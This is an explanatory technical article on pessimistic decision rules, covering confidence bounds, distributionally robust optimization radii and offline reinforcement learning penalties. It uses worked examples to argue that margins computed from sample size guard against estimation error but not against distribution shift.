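# Estimation uncertainty and distribution shift in pessimistic decision rules

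## What are pessimistic decision rules, and what two kinds of error must they guard against?

A pessimistic decision rule chooses between options using a deliberately low estimate of each option's value instead of the best available estimate. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use such rules when a choice has to rest on records of past decisions, such as a hospital's outcomes for patients given one of two treatments, or a shop's sales after each of two offers. These records, called logged data, show what happened after the option someone chose, but not what the other option would have done in the same case. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the usual reason for relying on them: where patients, students or customers are part of the system, experimenting with poor decisions can do real harm, while logs of normal operation can supply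 data without changing how people decide.

An estimate from logged data can mislead in two ways. The sample may be small, so chance moves the observed average away from the true one. Or the data may come from conditions different from those in which the option will be used. In many pessimistic rules, the degree of caution depends only on sample size, which doesn't reflect a change in conditions.

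### Why the option with the best estimate disappoints

If an analyst estimates the value of several options without bias and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. Its simplest illustration, which the EA Forum's *Optimizer's curse* entry quotes, has three options that are all truly worth zero, each estimated with a normally distributed error of standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst expects an average of 0.85 from an option worth zero. An option can rank highest because it is good or because its error is positive, so picking the highest estimate tends to select positive errors. The average shortfall shrinks as the true values lie further apart, and this pattern still held after *Correction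 to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced some faulty simulation results.

An analyst can be disappointed by an option without having made a bad decision. The three options above are equally good, so the analyst loses nothing by choosing any of them and is wrong only about how much the chosen option will bring. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, distinguish this overestimate from regret, the amount by which the chosen option's true value falls short of the best option's.

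Regret becomes a serious problem when the logs cover the options unevenly. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) construct a case with two options whose true values are 1 and 0, where each record has normal noise with standard deviation 1. All but one of the N records concern the good option. An analyst who picks the option with the higher average will choose the worthless one at least 7.5% of the time, however large N is. For large N the figure is nearer 16%, which is the chance that a single noisy reading of an option worth 0 exceeds 1. More records of the good option do not help, because the estimate for the bad option still rests on one noisy record.

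### Lower bounds and ambiguity sets

Pessimism deals with this by giving less trust to estimates based on few records. A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus a margin, chosen so that the bound lies below the true value with a stated probability, and the pessimistic rule picks the option with the highest bound. Suppose the two options again have 99 records for the good one and one for the worthless one, and we accept a 5% chance that some bound is wrong (the failure probability, α). The margin that Chen and colleagues use is then about 0.3 for the good option and about 3.2 for the worthless one. A lucky reading of 1.5 gives the worthless option a bound of −1.7, so the rule correctly picks the good option, whose average is close to 1 and whose bound is about 0.7. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns a course of action from rewards, researchers call the margin a penalty or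 bonus.

Jiang and Xie give a short argument for why this works in general. Suppose every lower bound is below its option's true value. The chosen option is then worth at least its own bound, which is at least as high as the best option's bound because the rule picked the highest. So the regret cannot exceed the distance between the best option's true value and its lower bound. Large errors on other, badly recorded options do not affect this limit. The argument depends on the bounds being valid, and an analyst who computes them from logged data can vouch for that only under the conditions that produced the log.

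Distributionally robust optimization (DRO), another pessimistic approach, looks for the decision that performs best under the worst probability distribution in a given set, called the ambiguity set (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2024). A common ambiguity set contains every distribution within some distance, called the radius, of the observed data.

If an option can only succeed or fail, its distribution is determined by one number, the success rate. If the observed rate is 62% and the radius is two percentage points, the ambiguity set runs from 60% to 64%. The worst member is 60%, the same value you get by subtracting a two-point margin from the observed rate.

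An estimation radius, r_n, is a radius or margin that the analyst derives from the sample size n. It shrinks as n grows, which suits its purpose. Kuhn and colleagues point out that when the radius falls to zero and the observed distribution converges on the true one, the robust problem becomes the ordinary problem of doing best on average.

### A known option at 60% and a new one at 62%

Suppose a known option succeeds 60% of the time, a rate established by long use, and a new option succeeded in 62% of n logged trials. The rule adopts the new option only if the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on its success rate exceeds 60%. Otherwise, it keeps the known option.

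The margin takes one line to work out. A success-or-failure outcome has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, the average of n independent trials has a standard deviation smaller by a factor of √n, and a normal distribution leaves 5% of its probability more than 1.645 standard deviations out on one side. The margin is therefore

1.645 × 0.5/√n.

With 400 trials, the margin is 4.1 percentage points and the lower bound is 57.9%, so the rule keeps the known option. With 1,000 trials, the bound is 59.4%, and the rule still keeps the known option. Above about 1,700 trials, the margin is less than two points and the rule adopts the new option. With 10,000 trials, the bound is 61.2%, and the new option looks like a safe choice.

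The lower-bound rule is slower to adopt a better option, but it reduces the risk of switching because of a lucky result. Suppose a new option has a true rate of 59%, slightly below the known option's 60%, and the log contains 400 trials. The new option's observed rate will exceed 60% about a third of the time, and an analyst who goes by the best estimate will then switch wrongly. An analyst who uses the lower-bound rule will switch wrongly only about 2% of the time. Berman and colleagues call this kind of decision "champion-challenger" and add a reason for caution, which is that most challengers will probably bring no improvement where a firm has already tested and optimized its champion.

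The rule in this example is also used in practice. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat it as a case of safe policy improvement, which means trying to beat a trusted baseline with high probability. They argue that when the evidence is weak, the responsible choice may be to fall back on that baseline or on a human expert. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) applies the rule to a driving system, which switches to a candidate policy once the high-confidence lower bound on the candidate's performance exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. The winner becomes the baseline for the next round. In each comparison, the bound and the estimate come from the same test dataset.

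### The same records, used somewhere else

Now suppose the new option's true success rate is 62% where the log comes from and 59% where people will use it, while the known option succeeds 60% of the time in both places. Adopting the new option is a mistake that produces ten fewer successes in every thousand uses. No amount of data from the same place can reveal this. Another ten thousand trials there would bring the estimate closer to 62% and raise the lower bound toward it, which would strengthen the case for the wrong option.

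Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, write the error of an average as a sum that makes the difficulty plain:

observed average − true value wanted = (observed average − true value where the data arose) + (true value where the data arose − true value wanted).

They call the first bracket variation due to sampling and the second variation due to distributional perturbation. In the running example, the sampling part is the distance between the observed average and 62%, which shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The distributional part is the three-point gap between 62% and 59%, which does not depend on n. An ordinary confidence interval accounts only for the sampling part. When the rule first adopts the new option, at 1,700 trials, its margin is two points, already less than the three-point gap.

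The source is the distribution that produced the data, and the target is the distribution that applies when the option is used. Distribution shift is a difference between source and target that more source data cannot remove. An environment is a site, population or period whose data come from one distribution, such as a clinic or a clinic in a single year. Environments easily come to differ in health records. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* lists new clinical protocols, seasonal variation and systematic recording errors among the causes, and notes that shift can also occur when a model moves to another site.

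The drop from 62% to 59% can have two different causes. Suppose each case in the log is also labeled easy or hard, the known option succeeds 60% of the time on both kinds, and the rule must choose the same option for every case.

| | Source | Target after covariate shift | Target after conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of easy cases | 60% | 45% | 60% |
| New option's success on easy cases | 70% | 70% | 65% |
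| New option's success on hard cases | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| New option's success overall | 62% | 59% | 59% |

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the observed inputs. For example, the target may have fewer easy cases, while the new option does as well as before on each kind of case. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) formally defines covariate shift as a difference between source and target in the proportions of the inputs, with the outcome depending on the inputs in the same way in both. Conditional shift is a change in how outcomes depend on the observed inputs. The new option may, for instance, become worse at easy cases even though the mix of cases is the same. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) calls this concept shift and notes that much of the existing work on distribution shift has dealt only with covariate shift.

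An analyst can correct for covariate shift without outcomes from the target, using only the share of easy cases there. That share is 45%, so the recomputed rate is 0.45 × 70% + 0.55 × 50% = 59%, and the rule keeps the known option. The same calculation fails under conditional shift, because the target's inputs look exactly like the source's and the recomputed rate is still 62%. The analyst can detect that the true rate has fallen only with outcomes from the target or some knowledge of how such rates tend to vary. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) points out that the usual covariate-shift assumption rules out conditional shift.

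The kind of shift an analyst faces depends partly on what the log contains. If nobody had recorded how hard the cases were, the analyst could not have seen the change in the mix, and the same fall to 59% would have counted as conditional shift. Real targets can also combine both kinds.

### What this means for choosing a level of caution

People who decide how cautious an automated system should be often have a single setting to adjust, such as the confidence level. Raising it does little to protect against the three-point drop in the running example. Going from 95% to 99% confidence widens the margin at 10,000 trials from 0.8 to 1.2 points, and the rule still adopts an option that will do worse than the one it replaces. Collecting more trials of the same kind does not help either, because it narrows the margin. Protection against the drop requires a separate allowance, the shift budget η,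 whose size must be based on something other than the number of trials.

Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, formulate the problem separately with and without shift. With shift, any guarantee requires the analyst to supply a known bound on the discrepancy between source and target. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025), a thesis on decisions from logged data, lists among its limitations that its methods implicitly assume an unchanged data-generating process, and warns that a large enough shift may make the results misleading.

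Such caveats are easy to overlook when a method moves from a paper into a running system. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma* reports that the operators of a widely used sepsis alert system had to switch it off during the COVID-19 pandemic because it could not adapt to changing patient demographics.

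## What does a radius computed from the sample size guarantee?

The margin in the running example, 1.645 × 0.5/√n, relies on a normal approximation. Statisticians, operations researchers and economists have other ways to compute a margin or radius from the sample size, and some of these protect against errors in a whole distribution rather than in one success rate. Most come with a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − α, and each guarantee is about the distribution that produced the data or a model fitted to it.

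### Hoeffding's margin

Wassily Hoeffding's 1963 inequality holds at every sample size and needs no normal approximation. If n independent outcomes each lie between 0 and 1 and have a true average of p, the chance that the observed average exceeds p by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²).

To prove this, take any positive number s. The chance that the total exceeds its expected value by nt is at most the expected value of exp(s × excess) divided by exp(snt). Because the trials are independent, that expected value is a product of n factors, one per trial. Each factor is at most exp(s²/8), because each outcome lies between 0 and 1. The chance is therefore at most exp(ns²/8 − snt). This is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals exp(−2nt²). Setting it equal to α and solving for t gives the margin

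√(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

At α = 0.05 the margin is 0.039 for n = 1,000 and 0.0039 for n = 100,000, so a hundred times the data makes it ten times smaller. With this margin, the rule in the running example adopts the new option after about 3,700 trials instead of 1,700. A bound that is valid at every sample size requires these extra trials. An analyst who compares K options and wants all the bounds to hold at once replaces α with α/K, which widens the margin fairly little. For 100 options with 1,000 trials each, it grows from 3.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Offline reinforcement learning uses similar margins for combinations of states and actions.

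The proof uses p only as the expected average of the logged trials, so the guarantee applies only to that average. The bound still holds if the success rate drifts while the log accumulates, but the rate of the next trial may then differ from the average over the logged trials.

### Wasserstein balls

Many decisions depend on more than one success rate. For example, a shop that sets stock levels for ten products needs to know how demands for them vary together. Building an ambiguity set for such a problem requires a measure of distance between distributions, and a common choice is the Wasserstein distance. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it travels. Turning a 62% success rate into a 60% rate means moving 0.02 of probability a distance of 1, from 1 (success) to 0 (failure), so the Wasserstein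 distance is 0.02. For a success-or-failure outcome, a Wasserstein ball is therefore an interval of success rates.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, center the ball on the observed distribution, which gives each of the n records a weight of 1/n. They take the radius from a result that Fournier and Guillin (2013) proved in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. Suppose the records are independent draws from one distribution in d dimensions whose extreme values are exponentially rare. The chance that the observed distribution lies at least ε away from the source is then at most

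c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(d,2))

for ε up to 1. The constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the dimension and on how rare extreme values are, and the case d = 2 needs a slightly different formula. Setting the expression equal to α gives the radius

r_n = (ln(c₁/α)/(c₂n))^(1/max(d,2)).

With probability at least 1 − α, the ball of this radius contains the source. Whenever it does, the worst expected cost in the ball, which the analyst computes, is an upper limit on the chosen decision's expected cost under the source. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the latter cost "out-of-sample performance". The term can mislead because it covers only new records from the source, not records from a different distribution.

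In one dimension this radius shrinks like 1/√n, as Hoeffding's margin does. In ten dimensions it shrinks like n^(−1/10), so halving it takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data, or about a million records for an analyst who has a thousand. Cutting it to a tenth would take ten billion times as much.

Fournier and Guillin give an example in which no better proof could give a faster rate. The source is spread evenly over a d-dimensional cube, which can be divided into about n small boxes with sides of about n^(−1/d). When n records fall at random into these boxes, a sizable share stays empty. The source's probability in the empty boxes lies roughly n^(−1/d) from the nearest record, so the total distance cannot shrink faster than that.

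The radius can shrink faster as the sample grows if the analyst knows more about the source. Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos (2023), in *Structured Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, consider data whose components are independent. With ten components, the analyst can build a one-dimensional ball for each, with a radius that shrinks like 1/√n. The chance that all ten balls contain their part of the source is the product of the ten separate chances, so an overall guarantee of 95% requires about 99.5% for each.

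In practice, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend choosing the radius by cross-validation or bootstrapping instead of their own formula, which gives a larger ball than the guarantee needs. Both methods test decisions on held-out or resampled data from the source, so they find a radius that works well on the source.

### Divergence balls and the standard error

An analyst can also build an ambiguity set by reweighting the logged records without changing their values. A divergence measures how far the new weights are from equal weights. *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong, 2016) studies sets that contain every reweighting with a divergence of at most ρ/n, where n is the sample size and ρ is a constant that depends on the confidence level.

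For the chi-squared divergence, which averages the squared relative changes in weight, the worst case takes a few lines to derive. Give record i the weight (1 + δᵢ)/n. The changes δᵢ must sum to zero, and the average of δᵢ² may not exceed ρ/n. The new weights move the average outcome by the average of δᵢ × (outcome i − average outcome). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this movement is at most √(ρ/n) × s, where s is the standard deviation of the logged outcomes. The worst weights reach this limit as long as none of them has to be negative. Therefore

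lowest average in the set = observed average − √ρ × s/√n.

The quantity s/√n is the standard error of the average. Duchi and colleagues prove the same expansion for a wide class of smooth divergences, with a remaining error that shrinks faster than 1/√n. The radius shrinks like 1/n, but the margin on the average shrinks like 1/√n because a divergence behaves like a squared distance.

For a one-sided 95% bound, Duchi and colleagues' rule sets ρ at 2.71, whose square root is 1.645. In the running example, s is √(0.62 × 0.38) = 0.485, so the margin is 1.645 × 0.485/√n. This is almost the same margin the example started with, and the rule selects the new option at about 1,600 trials. A robust optimizer and a statistician using a textbook confidence bound would make the same decision here because they are doing the same calculation.

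The radius guarantees that, as n grows, the chance that the bound holds for the source's true average approaches exactly 1 − α. Duchi and colleagues extend their analysis to records that depend on one another, such as the successive states of a process that settles into a stable long-run distribution. If the analyst ignores correlation that makes the variance of the average four times what it would be for independent records, a nominal 95% two-sided interval contains the true value only about 67% of the time. Duchi and colleagues derive a correction, and the corrected guarantee applies to the long-run distribution of the process that produced the data.

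*Recovering Best Statistical Guarantees via the Empirical Divergence-based Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Lam, 2016) shows that a divergence ball can give a correct bound without containing the source distribution. If an outcome can take ten values, a ball that contains the source distribution with 95% probability needs a ρ of about 16.9, whereas a two-sided interval for one average needs only 3.8. Lam compared the two choices in a simulated stock-ordering problem with 30 records and 1,000 repetitions. The larger ball was more cautious than intended, giving intervals that contained the true expected loss in more than 99% of runs. The smaller ball came close to the intended 95%.

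If the outcomes are continuous, the smaller ball never contains the source, because every distribution in the ball places all its probability on the n logged values and the source places none there. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn criticize such balls for this. Lam's result answers the objection when the analyst only needs to bound an average, but it guarantees nothing about the source beyond its expected outcome.

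### Models that a test would struggle to reject

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead suppose that a decision-maker has a baseline model, suspects that it is somewhat wrong, and wants protection against models that would be hard to distinguish from it using the evidence. *Quantifying Ambiguity Bounds Through Hypothetical Statistical Testing* (Balter and Pelsser, 2015) describes the procedure. The analyst sets a penalty for departing from the baseline, finds the worst-case model under that penalty, and calculates the detection-error probability, which is how often a statistical test would pick the wrong one of the two models. If this probability is low, the worst-case model is too extreme to be plausible, and the analyst tries again with a heavier penalty. When the test uses the available data, a longer record makes it possible to distinguish models that are closer together,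 so the permitted departure shrinks.

Balter and Pelsser turn the idea into an explicit radius. Suppose an alternative model adds a steady drift λ to the baseline, measured in units of the random noise per period. Over T periods the drift adds up to λT while the noise grows only to √T, so the drift stands out by a factor of λ√T. A test that wrongly rejects the baseline 5% of the time has an 80% chance of detecting the drift when this factor is 1.64 + 0.84 = 2.48. Balter and Pelsser therefore admit every model with

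|λ| ≤ 2.48/√T.

The same limit provably works when the drift varies randomly over time, because a constant drift at the limit is the easiest to detect. If the analyst lowers the required chance of detection from 80% to 50%, the 0.84 term becomes zero and the limit becomes 1.645/√T, which is the ordinary confidence margin with T in place of n.

An analyst could apply the 80% version to the running example by substituting the number of logged trials for T. The table compares the resulting margin, in percentage points, with Hoeffding's and the divergence ball's.

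| Margin | 1,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials | Trials before the rule adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 3.9 | 1.2 | 0.39 | about 3,700 |
| Divergence ball | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | about 1,600 |
| Detection test | 3.8 | 1.2 | 0.38 | about 3,600 |

In conference slides with the same title, Balter and Pelsser (2018) say T can be the future date at which someone would hypothetically run the test, the amount of extra data the analyst would take into account, or the period during which the model will stay the same. They do not intend T to be the number of past records. They deliberately keep past data out of the radius because they think a decision that relies only on past events cannot be robust.

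Their version therefore lets the analyst include a judgment about future change. In one of their examples, an investor who trusts the baseline completely puts 78% of wealth into shares. With T = 100 years the robust share is 26.5%, and with T = 200 years it is 41.6%. However much past data there is, the investor puts more into shares only by expecting a longer stable period. Balter and Pelsser also calculate that the caution in two calibrations of a portfolio model by the economist Pascal Maenhout corresponds to horizons of 122 and 25 years. An analyst who replaces T with the sample size loses this judgment and has only another estimation radius.

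Even in its original form, the 80% limits how easily a test on T periods of data could detect any model in the set. It is not the probability that the set contains the distribution the decision will be applied to.

### Smaller radii that still protect against sampling error

The Wasserstein radius shrinks slowly with the sample size n in many dimensions because the ball has to contain the source distribution itself. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, summarize two later papers that drop this requirement. Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019) require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same best decision as the source, so the radius can shrink like 1/√n. Gao (2023, subtitled *Breaking the curse of dimensionality*) proves finite-sample guarantees that do not worsen as the dimension grows. The proof uses a measure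 of how closely the possible loss functions can fit random noise, so the guarantees depend on the decision problem rather than on how hard it is to estimate the whole distribution.

A radius much smaller than the distance between the observed distribution and the source can be enough to bound the cost of a single decision. Suppose the decision's cost is a linear function of ten-dimensional data and changes by at most one unit per unit of distance. The worst case in a ball of radius r is then the observed average cost plus r. The observed average has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the cost, so r = 1.645σ/√n gives a 95% bound for that decision. With a million records, this radius is 0.0016σ, while the distance between the observed distribution and the source may still be on the order of n^(−1/10), or about 0.25.

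These smaller radii make decisions less conservative while still protecting against sampling error, but they also remove any protection against shift that the larger ball happened to provide. A ten-dimensional ball that shrinks like n^(−1/10) may still contain a nearby target even when n is large. That protection is accidental, because the ball's size depends on the number of dimensions and records, neither of which measures how far the target is from the source.

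### Correcting a forecast with held-out data

A more recent method corrects the center and shape of the ball as well as its size. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) starts with a forecasting model that gives a distribution of outcomes for each case, such as how long a power outage will last. For each past case not used to fit the model, the method computes the probability that the forecast gave to an outcome no larger than the actual one. If the forecasts are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model gives each outage a 90% chance of ending by a certain time, but only 80% do, it gives too little probability to long outages.

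From such discrepancies Zhou and colleagues estimate a correction that moves each forecast outcome to a new value, and they apply it to every distribution in the ball. They prove that the corrected ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − α if the radius is

Δ × [eₙ + √(ln(4/α)/(2m))].

Here Δ is the range of possible outcomes, eₙ bounds the error of a correction estimated from n held-out cases, and m is the number of scenarios simulated from the forecasting model. For outages of up to 48 hours, with α = 0.05 and 10,000 scenarios, the simulation term adds about 43 minutes to the radius. The radius tends to zero as m and n grow, because the simulation term shrinks with m and eₙ shrinks with n.

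If an analyst keeps fitting a bell curve to outcomes that do not follow one, more data will bring the fit closer to the best-fitting bell curve, but that curve still differs from the true distribution. A ball around it must have a radius at least as large as this gap to contain the truth, however much data the analyst collects. The correction can remove the gap. In simulations with uneven variance, heavy tails or rare extreme outcomes, Zhou and colleagues found that their method led to better decisions than refitting the same kind of model.

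The proof assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one distribution, and that the decision will face that same distribution. In one of the simulations, the population used to fit the model differs from the population at deployment. The method can correct that shift because the held-out cases, which are the source data for the guarantee, come from the deployment population. The formula makes no allowance for further changes in conditions after the analyst has collected those cases.

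Zhou and colleagues also tested the method on outage records from Indianapolis. They fitted the original model to data from 2014 to 2016 and then made monthly decisions from January 2017. Their corrected forecasts gave lower and steadier regret over most of the period than either leaving the model unchanged or refitting it. For this test they replaced the theorem's radius with one that they reset each month so that it would have achieved 90% coverage over the previous twelve months. This lets the radius respond to recent changes.

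### When the target falls outside the ball

A worst-case value is a bound for every distribution in the ambiguity set, so DRO can protect against shift if the target lies in the set. But a radius computed from the sample size gives a probability only that the set contains the source, or that the bound holds for some feature of the source, such as an average.

With enough data, the same guarantee implies that a shifted target lies outside the ball. Let D be the distance between the source and the target. If the ball contains the source, the observed distribution is within r_n of the source and therefore at least D − r_n from the target. When r_n is less than D/2, that distance exceeds r_n, so the target is outside the ball. In the running example, the source is at 62% and the target is at 59%, so D is three percentage points. With α = 0.05, the two-sided version of Hoeffding's radius, √(ln(2/α)/(2n)),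 falls below 1.5 points at about 8,200 trials. Beyond that sample size, the ball contains the source and excludes the target with probability at least 95%.

Requiring more confidence as the data accumulate does not prevent this. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn suggest letting the failure probability fall as exp(−√n), which makes an error extremely unlikely in a large sample. Hoeffding's margin then becomes n^(−1/4)/√2, which is 4.0 percentage points at 100,000 trials and 0.7 at 100 million.

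Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn want the radius to shrink to zero as data accumulate, so that the robust decision approaches the best decision for the source. A margin that stayed at three points would stop the rule from ever adopting the option with a 62% success rate, even in a place where conditions never change. Their method addresses their stated concern, the optimizer's curse, which arises even when the new data come from the same distribution. *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022) also presents this kind of robust optimization as a remedy for sampling errors.

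The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes overfitting to a small sample from a change between the source of the data and the place of use, and treats contaminated data as a third problem. It presents DRO as a way to address both overfitting and shift. Li and colleagues are more critical of the existing theory because most of its error bounds require a radius that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. In their view, this makes DRO a tool against overfitting but not against shifts of any real size. They point to a few exceptions, such as Azizian and colleagues (2023), who allow the radius to stay above zero, and they derive their own error bounds for a shifted target. To choose a radius with those bounds, an analyst needs some information about the shift, such as its size or direction.

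## Does pessimism in offline reinforcement learning guard against distribution shift?

Researchers often recommend the penalties in offline reinforcement learning as a remedy for distribution shift, even though these penalties shrink as records accumulate, like the margins in the previous section. The penalties protect against one problem these researchers call distribution shift, where a learned policy may take actions the log rarely covers, but not against a change in the environment. This is because they depend on how often an action appears in the log, not on whether it still works as it did.

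### Learning a policy from a log

In reinforcement learning, a decision-maker acts repeatedly, and each action can affect the situations that follow. A state describes the current situation, such as a patient's condition at a clinic visit. The decision-maker chooses an action, such as a treatment, receives a reward and moves to a new state. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state, and its value is its average total reward over a fixed number of steps, H. In the usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, the probabilities of each reward and next state depend only on the current state and action. Two clinics belong to the same environment if they share these probabilities.

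Ordinary reinforcement learning works by trial and error, often over millions of trials. In offline reinforcement learning, the system must produce a policy using only a log of past states, actions, rewards and next states, without trying anything new. This reference's running example is the simplest case, with one state, two actions and one step.

When a policy makes several decisions in sequence, it is much harder for a log to cover everything a new policy might do. If 10,000 patients each receive one of two treatments at random at ten successive visits, there are 1,024 possible treatment sequences and only about ten patients for each. A policy that changes the treatment at the first visit also changes patients' condition at the second, so it can soon reach states that were rare in the log.

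### Two meanings of distribution shift

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, use "distribution shift" for the difference between the sequences of states and actions in the logged data and those the best policy would produce. This difference can be called policy mismatch. Suppose doctors gave treatment A to 99% of patients with some condition, and the learned policy gives them treatment B. Patients respond to B as they did before, but the log has few examples of it. More records of B in such patients would solve the problem.

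After an environment change, the same action in the same state produces different rewards or next states. For example, an antibiotic may stop working because bacteria have become resistant to it. We cannot learn this from records made before the change, however many of them involve the antibiotic. If we treat the state and action as inputs, policy mismatch is a covariate shift, since only the mix of inputs changes, while the antibiotic's failure is a conditional shift.

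Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two sources. They point out that earlier work on offline reinforcement learning implicitly requires the data to come from the real-world environment. This requirement fails when engineers train a robot in a simulator and then use it in a physical building. Shi and Chi (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity*, add that logs often come from an outdated environment, and that the standard penalty no longer applies once the analyst allows for a changed environment. Both papers therefore supplement the penalty with a set of possible environments.

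### Pessimistic value iteration

The algorithm that Jin and colleagues analyze works backward from the last step, because the value of an early action depends on what happens afterward. At each step, it does the following for every state and action:

1. It estimates the action's value by adding the average logged reward to the average pessimistic value of the logged next states, which it has already computed.
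2. It subtracts a bonus, which is larger where the log has fewer records.
3. In each state, it chooses the action with the highest result. That result becomes the state's pessimistic value and feeds into the calculation for the preceding step.

The algorithm also raises negative results to zero and caps results at the most the remaining steps could yield. The penalty that offline algorithms subtract is called a "bonus" because systems that learn by trial and error add the same quantity to encourage them to try actions they know little about.

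If there are finitely many states and actions, the bonus can depend on a simple count. *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism* (2021) gives a basic version of the algorithm in which, for a constant C, the bonus is

C × H × log(HSA/α)/√N(s,a).

Here N(s,a) is the number of times the log records action a in state s at the given step, S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and α is the failure probability. The factor H appears because an error about the next state can affect all later rewards. The logarithm makes the bonuses valid for all HSA combinations of step, state and action at once. An action with no records gets the same bonus as an action with one record.

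This two-visit example uses a simplified bonus of 1/√N. Among patients who have improved by the second visit, continuing treatment had an average reward of 0.80 in 400 records, and stopping it had an average of 0.90 in four records. Subtracting bonuses of 0.05 and 0.50 leaves 0.75 for continuing and 0.40 for stopping. The policy therefore continues treatment, and the state "improved" gets a pessimistic value of 0.75. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.30 for patients who have not improved. At the first visit, doctors gave a certain drug 100 times, with no immediate reward, and 60 of those patients improved. The drug's estimated value is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.57, or 0.47 after subtracting a bonus of 0.10. Sparse records at the second visit thus lower the estimated value of treatments at the first.

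### What the regret bound covers

Jin and colleagues prove a limit on the learned policy's regret. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, every estimate in the algorithm lies within its bonus of the quantity it estimates. Then, with at least that probability,

regret ≤ 2 × Σₕ E\*[bonusₕ(sₕ, aₕ)],

where the sum runs over the H steps and E\* is the average over the states and actions that the best policy would encounter.

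The proof extends Jiang and Xie's argument about lower bounds to many steps. The factor of 2 arises because an estimate may already be one bonus too low before the algorithm subtracts another, so the best policy's calculated value can be below its true value by up to two bonuses per step.

Suppose a task has ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and every action the best policy takes has 10,000 records in its state. With a bonus of 1/√N, the regret is at most 2 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.2, out of a possible total reward of 10. If each action has only 40 records, the limit rises to about 3.2. Actions that the best policy never takes do not affect the limit, however poorly the log covers them. Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions are linear in known features, no method can improve on this kind of guarantee by more than factors that depend on the number of features and steps,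 so pessimism handles policy mismatch about as well as the data allow.

Both the regret and the average E\* refer to the environment that produced the log. The proof requires what Jin and colleagues call compliance, which means that, given the state and action, the logged rewards and next states must follow the same probabilities as the process in which the policy will act. Under this condition, people could have chosen the logged actions by any rule, changed the rule along the way or even tried to mislead the learner. The theorem therefore does not cover environment change, but it holds for any amount of policy mismatch, with a weaker limit where coverage is poor.

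A short calculation shows how much an environment change can add. Suppose the expected reward for each state and action differs by at most Δ at deployment, while the transitions stay the same. The value of any policy then changes by at most HΔ. The learned policy may be worse by that amount and a competing policy better by the same amount, so

regret at deployment ≤ regret limit from the log + 2HΔ.

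With ten steps and Δ = 0.05, the extra term is 1.0, five times the 0.2 in the well-covered case above. More records reduce the 0.2 but not the 1.0. Changes in transitions can cause even larger losses, because a single altered transition can affect every later reward.

### A well-documented action that gets worse

The effect on an actual choice is easiest to see with one state and one step. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bonus is again 1/√N. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that an action's average observed reward exceeds its true value by at least the bonus is at most e⁻², or about 13.5%. At deployment, action A's true value stays the same and action B's falls by 0.05.

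| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the log | 40 | 10,000 |
| Average reward in the log | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Bonus | 0.158 | 0.010 |
| Pessimistic estimate | 0.482 | 0.610 |
| True value at deployment | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The pessimistic rule chooses B, even though B's bonus is only a fifth of the drop. If each action had 10,000 records and the same average as now, the rule would choose A, which would score 0.63 to B's 0.61. The rule prefers B because B has more records, and it would do so whether or not B was stable. With only 40 records, A would need an average above 0.768 to be chosen.

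Choosing B is sensible if conditions stay the same, since A's average of 0.64 could easily be luck. It is still sensible if both actions lose 0.05, because their order doesn't change. The choice can go wrong when a change affects some actions more than others. The bonus equals the 0.05 drop for an action with 400 records and is smaller for any action with more.

A heavily used action may often be stable, because people have relied on it for a long time, but the number of records is a poor measure of stability. Ten thousand records from one clinic in one month get the same bonus as ten thousand from fifty clinics over ten years, although only the second log contains evidence about stability.

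### Disagreement between reward models

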